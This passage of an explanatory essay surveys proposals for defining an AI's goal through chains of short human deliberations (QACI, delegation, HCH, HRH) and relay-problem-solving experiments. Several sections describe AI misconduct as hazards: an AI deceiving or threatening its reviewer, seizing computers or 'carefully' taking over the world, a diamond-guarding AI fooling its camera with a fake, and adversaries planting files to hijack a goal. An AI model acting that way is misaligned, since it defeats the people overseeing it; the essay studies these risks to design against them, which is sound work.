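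In a simplified example, the world consists of only two facts. The file contains X7Q, and Cindy is at her desk. The program f separates X7Q from the rest of the world. The program g builds a world in which the file contains "2 + 2?" and Cindy is still at her desk. A day later, that world has a signed file containing 4. So H("2 + 2?") = 4, even though nobody in the original world asked Cindy to add anything.

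Nobody has a complete description of the real world, so the definition covers every universe that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to simpler ones. It also favours pairs of programs f and g that are short and fast, and altered worlds whose past closely resembles that of the original. If the file can be found at several moments, the definition uses the one closest in time. Two large records of the world, one from before the question and one from after it, help to narrow the search and might include a copy of Wikipedia.

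Each combination i of a universe and a location leads to some scoring function uᵢ. In the simplest version, the final score of an action a is a weighted average:

Score(a) = p₁u₁(a) + p₂u₂(a) + …

Here pᵢ is the weight of combination i, and the AI looks for an action with a high score.

No computer could work this out exactly. In *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, an earlier and simpler version, Leake calls the calculation "highly uncomputable" and relies on a powerful AI to approximate it. Leake is optimistic because even a human can make some helpful guesses about which actions the process would favour. This is easy to believe for obviously terrible actions, but it gives much less reassurance about fine distinctions Cindy might draw after several thousand days.

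### Why the file is random and the day is in the past

According to Leake, the file containing the question and answer only identifies which person, at which moment, the AI's goal refers to. Once the AI has found Cindy, it can learn about her by any means, such as asking her questions or scanning her brain. Leake was replying to a commenter who objected that a single exchange, especially one about random data, could never cover everything a brain might do. That objection would be decisive if the file were a training example from which the AI had to learn how Cindy thinks.

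A short file containing "hello" would match files on millions of computers. A random gigabyte is in effect a unique identifier, because it has eight billion bits and the chance that another random file of the same size is identical is 1 in 2^8,000,000,000. The file's length also limits Cindy's notes, because a replacement has to fit exactly where the original was.

This helps with the objection to Christiano's definition in which a hash replaces the brain scans. Like the hash, Leake's random file contains no information about Cindy's mind, but it is stored on a real computer with Cindy in front of it, so an AI that can investigate the world can start its investigation there.

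The day is in the past to keep the AI from manipulating Cindy. If the AI's goal depended on what she says tomorrow, the AI would have a reason to deceive her, threaten her or take over the keyboard. Leake's AI starts only after the real day is over, and the definition requires the question to come before the second record of the world, which comes before the AI's launch. The AI may scan or even harm Cindy later, but that doesn't change what she would have written on that day. It also can't choose a question that would confuse her into giving an easy goal, because the opening question is fixed and she writes all the later ones herself.

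These measures protect the reviewer only from the AI whose goal she is defining. The hypothetical day still includes an internet connection and other people. Someone could launch a hostile AI during it, which Leake lists as an unsolved problem.

Using the past also has a drawback, since the goal depends on the values Cindy had on one particular day. A character in the dialogue objects that people's values should be free to develop. Leake answers that a reasonable user wouldn't demand that everybody watch the most popular television show of 2023, but would ask for a world in which people can go on reflecting and choosing for themselves. Carlsmith's examples left open whether an earlier self should have authority over later ones, and this arrangement gives the earlier self that authority. Much therefore depends on whether the person chosen is reasonable.

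### Extensions

Leake expected the basic version to be easy to expand. The first proposal gave the user a day, and the dialogue assumes about a week. The designers could also record many intervals and have the definition select among them at random, which would capture the same user in different moods. Or they could record intervals with several people, who could then work on the problem together.

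Hypothetical users might even talk to one another, using a command that requests a video call with another interval. On the real day the command would do nothing, or the user would not send it, but the definition would specify that the call goes through on a hypothetical day. She could use a similar command to request a calculation too long for any real computer and receive the result in the next file. That would give her much of what Christiano's idealised computer T gave to H.

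A user can also ask for more than one successor. She might start fifty chains on the same question, each with a different line of thought, and have one more user compare the results. This would also test whether the results depend on order. Leake relies on such networks to protect against accidents too, such as a truck hitting one of the users.

Because a file can contain a program as well as prose, users could gradually build software and hand it down. An early Cindy might write a search tool for the notes, and a later one might add a proof checker. Leake expects this to pass on knowledge with very little overhead. It would certainly save reading time, but a user who relies on inherited software has to trust code that she doesn't remember writing and may not have time to inspect.

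### Are the counterfactuals well defined?

One commenter asked Leake how the proposal handles counterfactuals, which are often under-defined. For example, noise from the webcam produced the random file, but there is more than one way the file could have contained an English sentence instead. The camera might have happened to pick up noise that spells out the sentence, or it might have recorded the usual noise and the file then changed on the disk for no reason. Cindy would find slightly different evidence in each case. The difference may not matter on the first day, but over thousands of days, small differences could lead to different notes and eventually to different goals.

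Leake replied that the counterfactuals might be defined wrongly but wouldn't be under-defined, because the formula specifies which altered worlds count and how much weight each gets. That is true of the formula, but the commenter explained that they were worried about the mathematics itself being bad. In the dialogue, Leake concedes that an early version of the definition gives f and g a lot of freedom, "perhaps too much".

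The commenter suggested treating the right way to handle counterfactuals as one more thing the AI is unsure about, which it would work out by estimating how people would want it to reason. Leake thought this difficult and probably unnecessary, since accuracy should be enough. But accuracy helps only once we know which hypothetical world the AI should be accurate about. The formula averages over many ways of replacing the file, weighting them by features such as simplicity, speed and similarity of the past, but nobody has shown that people would choose those weights after thinking about it.

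Another critic found a problem in how users call on further users. Suppose that answers are either 0 or 1, and that a user returns "one minus whatever this very query returns". Neither answer works, because if the query returns 0 it should return 1, and if it returns 1 it should return 0. The underlying result is a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, which implies that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. So the users' language can't include a complete definition of the process that interprets it.

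The critic suggested a hierarchy in which each version of the process may refer only to versions below it. That would remove the contradiction, but someone would have to choose the height of the hierarchy, which would bring back a limit that Leake's open-ended chain was supposed to avoid. Leake and Persson's definition skips any answer that fails to evaluate and uses the remaining candidates. This handles a garbled formula, but it assumes a coherent rule for which formulas evaluate, and the critic doubted that such a rule exists for formulas that refer to the whole process.

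### Finding the wrong file

*A rough sketch* lists several ways the programs might locate something other than Cindy's file, even with sound counterfactuals. A program that works in the real world might return garbage in an altered one, and there might be enough garbage to outweigh the real answers. Quirks in how a computer encodes its programs might dominate the scores. The sketch's search could also find users answering questions at any point in time, including the future, which is one reason later versions take the closest match.

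Leake distinguishes two kinds of error, naive and adversarial, that affect the average very differently. A naive error picks out a random piece of the universe that happens to fit, while an adversarial error picks out a file that some other intelligence planted to gain control over the AI's goal.

Suppose Cindy's chain gives action A a score of 0.8 and action B a score of 0.3. If a tenth of the total weight falls on random errors that average 0.5 for both actions, A ends up with 0.77 and B with 0.32, so the errors hardly matter. If an adversary holds that tenth instead and scores A at 0 and B at 1, A still wins by 0.72 to 0.37. The adversary needs more than a third of the weight to make B win. But if the chain scores the actions at 0.80 and 0.79, an adversary with only 5% of the weight can make B win by about 0.80 to 0.76. An AI that searches a huge number of actions will probably find many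 that the chain scores almost equally, and an adversary with a small share of the weight could choose among them.

One critic therefore proposed that the AI pick one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its weight, and follow only that one. If 5% of the weight is hostile, this gives a 95% chance of avoiding any hostile influence and a 5% chance of giving a hostile hypothesis full control. The critic wasn't sure this was safer. Leake prefers averaging because, unlike random choice, it leads the AI to avoid actions that might turn out to be terrible, as in Christiano's *Indirect decision theory*.

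Planted files are a concern even though a chance match is very unlikely, because the definition considers every universe that a program could generate, and some of those contain powerful intelligences with a motive to cheat. Quantum mechanics might make the problem worse. On the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome of a random process occurs in some branch of reality, so every possible file exists somewhere, and an alien intelligence could surround each one with a fake Cindy. Leake doesn't know whether this would work and has asked for help from people who understand the physics better. The signature is supposed to make forgery difficult, and a bargaining rule might replace the average so that hostile scoring functions gain less from threats. Leake and Persson present this rule only as a possibility.

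### Can anyone give an AI such a goal?

Several readers made the more basic objection that nobody knows how to build the second program in the Cindy story. Developers train today's language models on text and feedback, and there is no known way to make the value of a particular formula such a model's goal. One critic thought deciding what to do with such a program was not really the hard part. Leake asked what the critic would do with it. The critic expected that by the time anyone could build one, research would have found better options, such as AI systems that accept correction.

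In defence of the work, another reader argued that it is progress just to define a goal that would lead to a good future if an AI pursued it, because this gives researchers a definite target. That seems right if the goal would in fact lead to a good future, but the errors discussed above leave this unproven.

Leake defends working on the two problems separately. The first is to write a goal that refers to the right thing, assuming an AI can pursue it. The second is to build an AI that can pursue such a goal, assuming the goal is right. The dialogue deliberately says almost nothing about the second problem, because Leake believes that publishing a method for making AI pursue a coherent goal, before anyone has a safe goal to give it, would soon kill everyone. On this view, the lack of a published solution is weak evidence that the problem is hard. The lack of publication also leaves outsiders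 unable to tell whether anyone has made progress.

The dialogue describes a "one-shot" AI, which returns a single action, such as a command for a computer to run, and then stops. Leake expects that action to build and launch a better AI. Until then, the first AI has to be isolated from everything except its output channel, because its only goal is to find a high-scoring action and it might otherwise seize the world's computers to search for one. A commenter thought that an AI under so many constraints would probably have to be strongly superintelligent before it worked at all, and preferred a design whose abilities people could increase gradually. Orthogonal has argued that scoring actions allows for weaker systems, which could return something modest, such as readable advice on how to get through the most dangerous period.

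The AI might act before it has a good idea of what Cindy would say. In the story, it "very carefully" hacks the internet and takes over the world to improve its estimate. When one reader asked why it would be careful, Leake answered that it could already guess that Cindy's goal, whatever it turned out to be, would count heavily against destruction. Another participant feared instead that an AI this unsure of its goal might do nothing forever. Either could happen, depending on the probabilities the AI starts with. Leake has acknowledged that an AI that understands its goal only eventually could be a problem, and hopes that developers could check its guesses before releasing it.

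Critics also asked what would happen if no utility function deserves to be maximised. Leake replied that this would be a problem only if no action were better than any other. If Cindy concluded that maximising anything was a mistake, she could give the highest score to building an assistant that accepts correction and helps people look for a better plan. This is a persuasive argument that the format can express such a conclusion. It also makes the scheme less ambitious than it first appears, since a successful chain might end with a recommendation to take a different approach to alignment.

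Leake still defended the project in undated comments on the EA Forum, writing that "if alignment is hard we need my plan". Leake also mentioned a possible second version that would drop the random file and identify the user as whoever is interacting with the computer the AI runs on. That version does not appear to have come out by October 2026, and there is no sign that anybody built or tested the original in 2025 or 2026. Leake and Persson's formalisation still seems to be the most complete account, but it assumes that some components exist, including the function that produces signatures, without fully specifying them.

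## What other ways are there to link short deliberations?

Linking short turns requires deciding what each reviewer forgets, what passes to the next reviewer, who chooses that reviewer and when the work stops. In a plain chain, only notes are kept after a reset, and the designer sets the order of the reviewers.

Three other proposals link short deliberations differently. Delegation lets people keep their memories and choose whom to trust next, HCH arranges reviewers in a tree, and HRH lets the reviewers in each round rewrite the procedure for the next.

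### Delegating to tomorrow's self

Christiano returned to indirect normativity, which he had formalised in 2012, in an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. The report describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond and plans by predicting what a camera will show. The AI might find a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake that looks perfect on camera. To predict that picture, it must in some sense know about the fake, and the report's main problem is how to train it to reveal this when asked.

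If researchers solved that problem, people could get honest answers to factual questions about the future, but they still couldn't ask how good an action's consequences would be. Judging the distant future may require concepts that nobody has yet, such as those needed to decide whether an alien form of life matters morally. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask each person to judge only what would happen to her over the next 24 hours, and to choose someone she trusts to make the harder judgements. By default she chooses herself a day later, but she may pick someone wiser or a machine.

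Suppose Nadia's AI is deciding whether to lock her door tonight. The first three links might go like this:

1. Today's Nadia asks the AI about two possible versions of herself tomorrow. If the AI locks the door, she gets her dinner, and if it doesn't, she misses a meal. She picks the Nadia who ate, H₁.
2. H₁ compares people who might exist a day later. In one future she has spent the day talking to a biologist, and in another she was ill. She picks the Nadia who learned something, H₂. Since H₁ is still in the future, the AI has to predict this choice.
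3. H₂ thinks the biologist would judge better than any version of herself, so she picks the biologist, H₃. The AI has to predict this choice too.

The process runs for a long time, and the AI then chooses today's action by predicting how much the final delegate would like it. Nobody loses any memories. Delegation limits how far ahead each person has to look, but not how long she has been thinking. If Nadia always delegated to herself, she would grow older with every link, and whatever long reflection does to people could happen to her, though she would at least be living an ordinary life meanwhile.

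Christiano and colleagues accept that small errors at each link could make the process go badly wrong. They compare the process to a bucket brigade and argue that ordinary life carries the same risk, because people's choices today affect who they will be tomorrow. The comparison with ordinary life is fair, but it shows only that delegation need not be worse than what people already do. The scheme also assumes that an AI can keep people safe and fairly happy while it gathers resources for them, and that people are content for it to do little else until they have worked out what they want.

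Dai asked Christiano why he preferred delegation to his 2012 version. Christiano was mainly worried, as Dai had been at the time, that an AI able to acquire power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. Delegation relies on easier predictions about people, and on predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI would need to make anyway. Christiano also worried, though less, that hypothetical people very unlike anyone alive might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones. The delegates live in the real world under an AI's protection, and ideally none of them could tell that they were helping to define a goal, whereas Cindy in Leake's story can work this out as soon as she opens the file.

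Dai doubted that the AI could predict these people either. A power-seeking AI needs to understand likely futures, but a series of delegates could lead to somebody in a very unlikely future, with strange features that the AI understands badly. If each choice halved the probability of that future, twenty choices would reduce it to about one in a million. Christiano answered that he had in mind delegates very similar to the people who would actually exist, partly because very alien ones scared him. He also expected the AI to reason about them only in the abstract, without predicting anything specific they would say.

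Abstract reasoning might be enough for some purposes. An AI can foresee that future people will be unhappy if they are powerless, whatever else they believe, and this gives it a reason to protect them and keep their options open. But this reasoning doesn't help the AI with choices that depend on what future people will value.

### When a delegate regrets the past

Suppose the three-hundredth delegate discovers that the AI has no way to get her food tonight. She doesn't find any version of herself tomorrow attractive, and she wishes the AI had acted differently weeks ago. The AI ought to learn from this now, while it can still avoid the situation. But the delegates only choose among later people, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that using her complaint would make the scheme much more complicated.

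In his exchange with Dai, Christiano sketched a way to do it. Delegates would state what they want for their own future without knowing whether the AI can provide it. If the AI predicts that it would fail them, it goes back to the start and considers a different course. This seems workable for a missing dinner, but it works less well for a delegate who has become wise enough to see that something in her past was a mistake. She may prefer to keep quiet, because her complaint would lead the AI to choose a future in which she never exists. Christiano said it wasn't clear how to handle that. The problem doesn't come up in a plain chain of real people, because a reviewer risks nothing by writing that the work went wrong on day four.

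Delegates can also go wrong without noticing anything to regret. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer whose ten-second advertisement leads a viewer to decide, five years later, to devote her life to making paperclips. She would have had no reason on any single day to reject the next day's self. They suggest comparing her with the versions of herself who saw other advertisements. If almost all of them would dislike the paperclips, the AI should discount the one who doesn't.

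They offer the air people breathe as a counterexample to this remedy. If most possible atmospheres slowly drove people mad, most of the versions would be mad, and averaging would favour the mad versions' opinion. They would therefore set the average aside when one situation is closest to the conditions in which humans evolved. This rule is easy to apply to an atmosphere, but it is much harder to say which intellectual surroundings are natural for a person deciding what to do with a galaxy.

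### A tree of helpers

In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Christiano describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine gives exactly the answer Hugh would give if he had the machine, so Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies. Christiano calls this arrangement HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". He considered it the best precise definition he knew of "a human's enlightened judgment", though in another version of the post he also called it "a pretty problematic model".

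For the hospital that has to ration a new treatment, a small tree might look like this:

```
Q: Should younger patients get the treatment first?
├── A: Would that save more years of life?
│   ├── A1: How much longer do younger patients live with it?
│   └── A2: How much longer do older patients live with it?
└── B: Would that be unfair to anyone?
    ├── B1: Which patients would lose most under the rule?
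    └── B2: Do older patients have a claim to an equal chance?
```

Each line represents one person with one day to work. The person at the top writes questions A and B, and the two people who receive them each write two more. The four people at the bottom answer without help, and their answers go back up.

This tree has seven people, as did the earlier chain of daily reviewers. In the chain, the third reviewer tried to repair the rule after reading the second's note about disabled patients. In the tree, the person answering B1 might notice a similar problem and report it to the person working on B, who reports it to the person at the top. The person working on A never hears about it. That protects the answer to A from mistakes made under B, but the person at the top has to reconcile the two answers alone in one day.

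The definition assumes that answers arrive instantly, since otherwise the person at the top would spend her day waiting for them. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* considers what to do with real workers, who have 15 minutes each. Pausing the clock while a worker waits for an answer would give her extra time to think. Ought prefers to have a new worker take over from the written record after every sub-question. A single position in the tree then becomes a short chain of workers, who use the record as their notes.

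### How the tree ends

One of Christiano's readers asked how the chain of questions would ever end. If Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, every copy of him below will do the same. Another reader replied that the process can end if people answer what they can and otherwise ask only about smaller parts of the problem. They could also pass along a record of the questions so far to avoid repeating them.

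Without some discipline of this kind, the definition may not pick out a single answer. If every Hugh forwards the question unchanged and repeats the reply he gets, both "yes" and "no" are consistent with the definition. This is the opposite of the problem with QACI's self-referring query, which had no consistent answer. Christiano agreed that HCH can have several solutions, and said that somebody would have to rule out a bad one.

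A fixed budget of turns forces the tree of sub-questions to end. In Ought's version, the person at the top starts with a set number of turns and passes some of them on with each sub-question. With seven turns, she could use one herself and give three to each of two people, who would each use one and pass on two. Unused turns go back to whoever assigned them. HCH is the limiting case with no cap on the budget.

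Ought describes a plain chain in the same notation. Each worker H receives the problem x, the number of turns remaining and the latest partial answer. For three turns:

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The innermost worker goes first and knows that two more will follow, and the outermost sees that zero remain, so she knows she has to finish. Telling reviewers how many will follow them would be useful in any chain of fixed length, because a reviewer who doesn't know she is the last may spend her day starting a new line of inquiry.

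Nobody knows how much a large tree could achieve. A reader asked Christiano about a tree with ten levels, in which each person gets a day and ten questions. He guessed that this was about enough to get from knowing no calculus to understanding general relativity, at least if people could also pass on references to material without copying it out. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The reader pointed out that a day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus.

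Such a tree would contain about 1.1 billion people and three million years of work. Some of that work would be wasted, since separate branches might unknowingly prove the same minor result thousands of times. But nobody in the tree would understand more than a person can learn in a day, and the disagreement is about whether that matters. The tree might succeed if general relativity can be put together from pieces that no single person understands as a whole, but another billion people wouldn't help if somebody has to hold most of the theory in mind at once.

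### One answer or a conversation

Each helper in the hospital's tree returns one answer and disappears, which alignment researchers call weak HCH. Suppose B tells the person at the top that the rule would be unfair to disabled patients, and she wonders whether it would help to count no more than ten extra years of life for anybody. She has to ask a new helper and explain everything B had already understood.

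In strong HCH she can go back to B, who remembers the work, and continue the exchange. She can also return to B as he was before her follow-up and ask him something else, so that neither question influences the answer to the other. This would be a convenient way to test whether conclusions depend on the order of the arguments.

The post *Weak HCH accesses EXP* formally compares weak and strong HCH by the hardest problems that systems trained on each model could solve in principle. It places weak HCH at EXP, the problems a computer can solve in time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. Strong HCH reaches R, which contains every yes-or-no problem a computer can solve, however long it takes. These results are about idealised systems and are not evidence that a conversation would improve the hospital's decision.

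The extra power comes partly from giving up the reset. A helper who has answered 500 follow-up questions has been thinking for a long time and may be as attached to his ideas as any lone philosopher. One reader of Christiano's work noticed that the person at the top might never need to split the question, because she could keep questioning the same capable helper. This can't quite happen with real people, since nobody can return a helper to an earlier state of mind. Ought proposes giving each message to a different worker, who reads the exchange so far. That restores the reset, but also the risk that the record leaves out something the previous worker knew.

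Christiano also defined versions of HCH that machine learning might approximate. In one, a program predicts what a person would say if she could consult that same program. This differs from predicting the answer of the whole infinite tree, which nobody could check against a real case. He expected the practical version to make worse predictions, and didn't know whether it would stay faithful to the person's judgement. A more guarded person would make the system less capable but more likely to reflect her interests.

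### Letting each round rewrite the rules

Delegation and HCH leave their basic procedure fixed. In Humans Reflecting on HRH, or HRH, a person receives the goal produced by the previous round along with information about the real world. She deliberates for a while, then returns a better goal and a better procedure for the next round. If uₖ is the current goal, Pₖ the current procedure and wₖ what the round learns about the world, then:

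(uₖ₊₁, Pₖ₊₁) = Pₖ(uₖ, wₖ)

The first round might be one person thinking for a day. She might hand over to a panel of twelve with a month to work, and the panel might decide to run experiments or build AI systems to help. If the people in any round became convinced that HCH was the best way to think, they could adopt it.

The proposal responds to the suspicion that some kinds of moral progress could never come out of a process of reflection. It isn't presented as something anyone could build. Its central argument is that no procedure people could devise does better than HRH by more than a constant factor. If people could devise a better procedure, P, then a person inside HRH could devise it too, and would make it the procedure for the next round. From then on HRH is P, so it lags only by the time taken to find P. If finding P takes a year and P then needs ten years, HRH needs eleven. The same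 reasoning applies to the choice of people, the starting conditions and the precautions against accidents.

The proposal concedes that this looks like cheating. The defence is that people must use their present way of thinking to invent any better one, so they start from the same place inside HRH or outside it.

But the argument assumes, without support, that a person would do what she could do. Suppose P includes a rule that nobody may act on an overwhelming argument until a month after hearing it. A first-round reviewer who has just heard such an argument may instead adopt a procedure that forbids further objections to it, and then no later round will look for P. If one first round in ten ended like this, HRH would fail at least 10% of the time however long it ran, and people who had started with P would have avoided those failures. An allowance for delay doesn't cover this loss, because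 the loss is permanent. The argument therefore depends on early rounds doing no lasting damage, which is much of what anyone would want a reflection procedure to guarantee.

A commenter raised a related objection, citing the hungry delegate in the appendix by Christiano and colleagues. The delegate wants to change an earlier decision, but HRH only passes decisions forward. A later round can repeal a bad procedure only if that procedure still lets it consider repeal. A plain chain of fixed length is safer in this one respect, because an overconfident reviewer can write misleading notes but can't cancel the next turn or choose who reads them.

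Even if no round did any damage, the process might never settle. One round might give authority to a panel that distrusts intuition. That panel might decide it had been too rigid and hand over to people who rely on intuition, who might then restore the first panel. The result would depend on when somebody stopped the process, and HRH has no rule for stopping. Its author named endless oscillation as an unsolved problem. One idea was to extract estimates of the final answer along the way, but nobody has shown that those estimates would converge.

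The optimality claim is also relative to what people can reach. There may be better goals that no process starting from human beings, including HRH, would ever find. Another commenter noticed that the definition requires each round to produce a utility function, though people might decide on reflection that an AI should have some other kind of goal. Letting a round change the form of the output would easily fix this, but the procedure as originally defined couldn't revise that requirement, even though it was designed to revise everything.

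### Who picks the next person

| Scheme | Reset | Passed on | Next reviewer | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain | All memory of earlier turns | Notes | Fixed by the designer | After a set number of turns, or when a reviewer declares the work finished |
| Delegation | Nothing, if the delegate is a later self | Authority to judge, usually with the person's own memories | The current delegate's choice, as the AI predicts it | After a long run of no fixed length |
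| HCH | Each new helper starts fresh, but in strong HCH remembers the exchange | Questions go down and answers come back | A copy of the same person | When nobody asks anything further, or the budget runs out |
| HRH | Up to the current procedure | A goal and a procedure | The current round's choice | No rule |

The choice of the next reviewer strongly affects value drift. In a chain or tree of simulated copies, every new reviewer begins with the original person's values, so a change can spread only through the text. In delegation and HRH, it can also spread through the choice of people. Someone whose views have shifted slightly will tend to place more trust in people who share the shift, and may choose one of them as her successor. A delegate who knows this could correct for it by picking a critic, but neither scheme requires her to.

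Ought outlines a design in which no worker makes this choice. Every position in the tree stays open after its first answer, and an algorithm repeatedly selects one and shows it to a new worker, who makes a small improvement or passes. Any change marks the connected positions as out of date, so someone will revisit them. The person at the top no longer has to get everything right in one sitting, and later workers can fix a poor division of the question. However, Ought has only a best guess about how to budget such a tree, and looping over every position could take very many turns.

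## How well do people solve problems in relay?

A chain can work only if people can pick up a stranger's unfinished work, improve it in a short turn and leave it usable for the next person. Researchers can test this with volunteers today, using problems whose answers they can check. The main experiments have used programming puzzles, video games, a rolling wheel and make-believe tools, not questions about values.

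### The Relay Game

In 2017 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, turned some of Christiano's ideas into a game he called relay programming. A game master emails a hard programming problem to the first player, who works on it for ten minutes and must then write the email that the second player will receive. The game continues with new players until someone solves the problem.

His sample problem came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a short program. The task is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to form exactly five cubes, counting the original. The digits of 41063625, for example, form three: 41063625 itself (345³), 56623104 and 66430125. Shlegeris didn't know how to solve the problem. He expected to make little progress in ten minutes, but gave himself a 75% chance of solving it in five hours.

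He suggested that players keep a list of tasks at the top of the email. The first player might think of three approaches and ask later players to look into each one and summarise how promising it was. Later players would then pursue the best. If that approach failed, whoever discovered this would record what had happened and send the next player back to the summaries. Some players might only shorten the notes.

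Shlegeris expected relay to do little harm to some kinds of work, such as building the visible part of an app, which is a series of small and fairly obvious steps. He thought this would take less than twice as long in relay, unless the players had very different programming styles. But he doubted that any number of copies of him, working in ten-minute turns without translation tools, could turn a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French.

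Ben Goldhaber ran the game with Evans and the team at Ought from September to November 2018. They were interested in factored cognition, the idea that people can solve complex problems by splitting them into pieces that can each be solved by someone who doesn't know the whole problem. Players shared an online document for notes and an editor for code. The first player saw only the problem, each player had ten minutes, and the chain ended when an answer passed Project Euler's automatic check. One of the simpler problems was to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. A problem would have taken one player working alone 20 to 90 minutes.

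The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, put in 48 hours of work and solved four. The chain grew to more than five people on 25 of the problems.

Forty-eight hours is 288 ten-minute turns, or about seven per problem. The other 15 problems had chains of five people or fewer, so each got at most 50 minutes of work if nobody played twice. Many chains therefore stopped after less working time than one slow player might have needed.

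### What happened in individual chains

On a counting problem called Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work and reached the correct answer. On Empty Chairs, seven people steadily improved a solution that required a lot of mathematics, but they didn't finish it.

After 13 attempts at the Project Euler problem "A Scoop of Blancmange", the final answer was wrong by 0.00000001. The problem counted as unsolved because Project Euler marks answers only as right or wrong, without indicating how close they are.

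The longest chain, of 41 players, worked on Pandigital Step Numbers. In a step number, each digit differs from the next by one, as in 3454, and the players had to count the step numbers that contain all ten digits. Their program recorded which digits a number had used, but one faulty line left out the first digit. After nearly seven hours, the players had made substantial progress but had not fixed the bug. Goldhaber and Evans thought it had probably contributed to the failure, because the problem was too large and complex for a player to find the mistake easily in ten minutes.

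A small test could have revealed the mistake. Ten different digits that change by one at each step must run straight up or straight down, and a number can't start with 0, so the only ten-digit number that qualifies is 9876543210. A program that doesn't count the first digit would treat the 9 as missing and find no such number. A player who tried this test would have known within a minute or two that something was wrong, though not where, and could have left the test in the notes for everyone else.

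### What players said about the notes

One player said the game felt like returning to their own project after a break. Without the right notes on what they had tried and what to do next, they had to spend time working it out again. On some problems this player could follow the solution so far and add to it, but on others they found a ten-page document that listed everything anybody had tried and gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten minutes.

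The same player made the most progress when the notes contained a specific task. One problem needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a player could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Debugging was harder to hand over because it often required understanding both the problem and the code.

Players also invented ways to make the notes quicker to use. They added labels in square brackets and struck through text so later players could decide what to read or skip. The document for a problem called Prime Triples Geometric Sequence became so messy that some players spent their turns tidying it and writing out next steps.

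A reader of the results suggested telling one player in every few to do nothing but organise the notes. The reader expected that players would otherwise try to write code, get stuck and start tidying the notes only after much of their turn had gone. Players had written a similar strategy into at least one document. Goldhaber's team did not test whether such an instruction would let a chain of players solve problems it had previously failed to solve.

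### Why four solutions do not settle the matter

Relay produced only four solutions from 40 problems. Goldhaber and Evans wrote that it was less efficient than having one person do the work, but when they discussed the evidence they said only that this was "probably" so. They had not rigorously compared relay with people working alone. The players were beginners at relay and might have learned to divide problems and coordinate better. Most of them worked on only a few problems, and the smaller number who did much of the work were spread thinly over all 40. Goldhaber later said he couldn't tell whether the poor result came from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

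An unfinished chain also has no finishing time to compare with a solo player's, and Empty Chairs might have needed one more turn or fifty.

However, thin coverage doesn't explain why the 41-person chain failed. Those players spent more than four times as long as the slowest solo player was supposed to need. This one case shows that adding turns doesn't always make a chain succeed.

### Learning a video game from strangers

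Other chains have done much better. For *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) organised 80 paid online workers into ten chains of eight. Each person played ten simple Atari-style games, with instructions that covered only the controls. In one game, the player has to pick up a key and reach a door while avoiding monsters.

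Each game had between four and six levels, and a player who died twice had to stop and write a message for the next player. The next player read the message and started the same game from the beginning. When that player's turn to write came, the message screen already contained the text they had received, which they could edit, extend or delete. Part of each player's bonus depended on how well the next player did, so people had a reason to write something useful.

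The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games. Each later player in the chain completed about 1.5 more levels, on average, than the one before, with a standard error of 0.4, so an eighth player could expect to complete ten or eleven more levels than a first player. Players also needed about four fewer key-presses to finish a level with each handover, with a plausible range of less than one to about seven.

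Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people from an earlier experiment who had played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain got as far as the average solo player and used about as many lives. A chain of eight people with two lives each therefore learned about as quickly as one person with sixteen lives. This is encouraging for efforts to replace one long attempt with several short ones.

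The comparison has weaknesses. The solo players worked on a different website for different pay, and having unlimited lives may have changed how much they explored. They could also restart from the last level they had reached, whereas each new player in a chain had to start from the first level. That probably put the chains at a disadvantage. On the other hand, counting lives ignores the time that chain players spent reading and writing. The median session lasted 47 minutes for the first five players in a chain and 57 minutes for later players, although some of the extra time may have gone into playing more levels.

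The messages grew from a median of two sentences to six. Players tended to do better after messages that explained how a game worked or what to do in it. Descriptions of the sender's own experience or ignorance had no clear benefit, and neither did length once the analysis accounted for content. These findings are correlations, and they rely on the language model GPT-3 to sort the sentences into types, with about 79% accuracy.

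In some games, results varied widely from one player to the next, and someone who failed the first level might follow someone who had finished the whole game. Chains often recovered at the next turn. Players who did badly edited the message less than those who did well, so good advice often stayed in it. Tessler and colleagues point out that the editable message helps to preserve knowledge, and that chains in which each player writes a new message from scratch might not do as well.

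Players in the Relay Game were more exposed to one another's mistakes than video-game players are. They inherited a half-built program, and one faulty line in it affected everything that came later. A video-game player inherits advice and then plays the whole game, so a bad turn may do no lasting harm.

### A better wheel without a better theory

The game players could usually explain what they had learned. In an experiment published in 2019, Maxime Derex and three collaborators tested whether a chain can also improve something its members don't understand. French university students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, and students could slide a weight along each one to any of 12 positions, which gives 20,736 arrangements.

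Each student had five tries. The next student saw the last two arrangements and how well each had worked, then had five tries too. The experiment used 14 chains of five students. As in the video-game experiment, it paid people partly according to how well their successor did.

The average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour on the first students' last try to 145.7 after five students. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the chains made about 70% of the improvement still possible after the first student. The students also predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The first students scored 4.6 on average and the last 4.5, so the wheels got faster without the students understanding them any better.

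In another 14 chains, students also wrote down a theory of the wheel for their successor. Two things determine the wheel's speed. It gathers speed more easily if its weights are close to the axle, and it gets a faster start if its centre of mass begins high up. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only 6 received one that covered both. Another 15 received one about only the distance from the axle, 17 received one about only the centre of mass, and 18 received something irrelevant.

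Students who inherited the axle theory mostly built balanced wheels, so they could not see what an off-centre weight does. They did better than students without a theory on questions about the axle, and worse on questions about the centre of mass. Students who inherited the centre-of-mass theory showed the opposite pattern. In both cases, a partly correct theory led students to explore less and miss what it left out.

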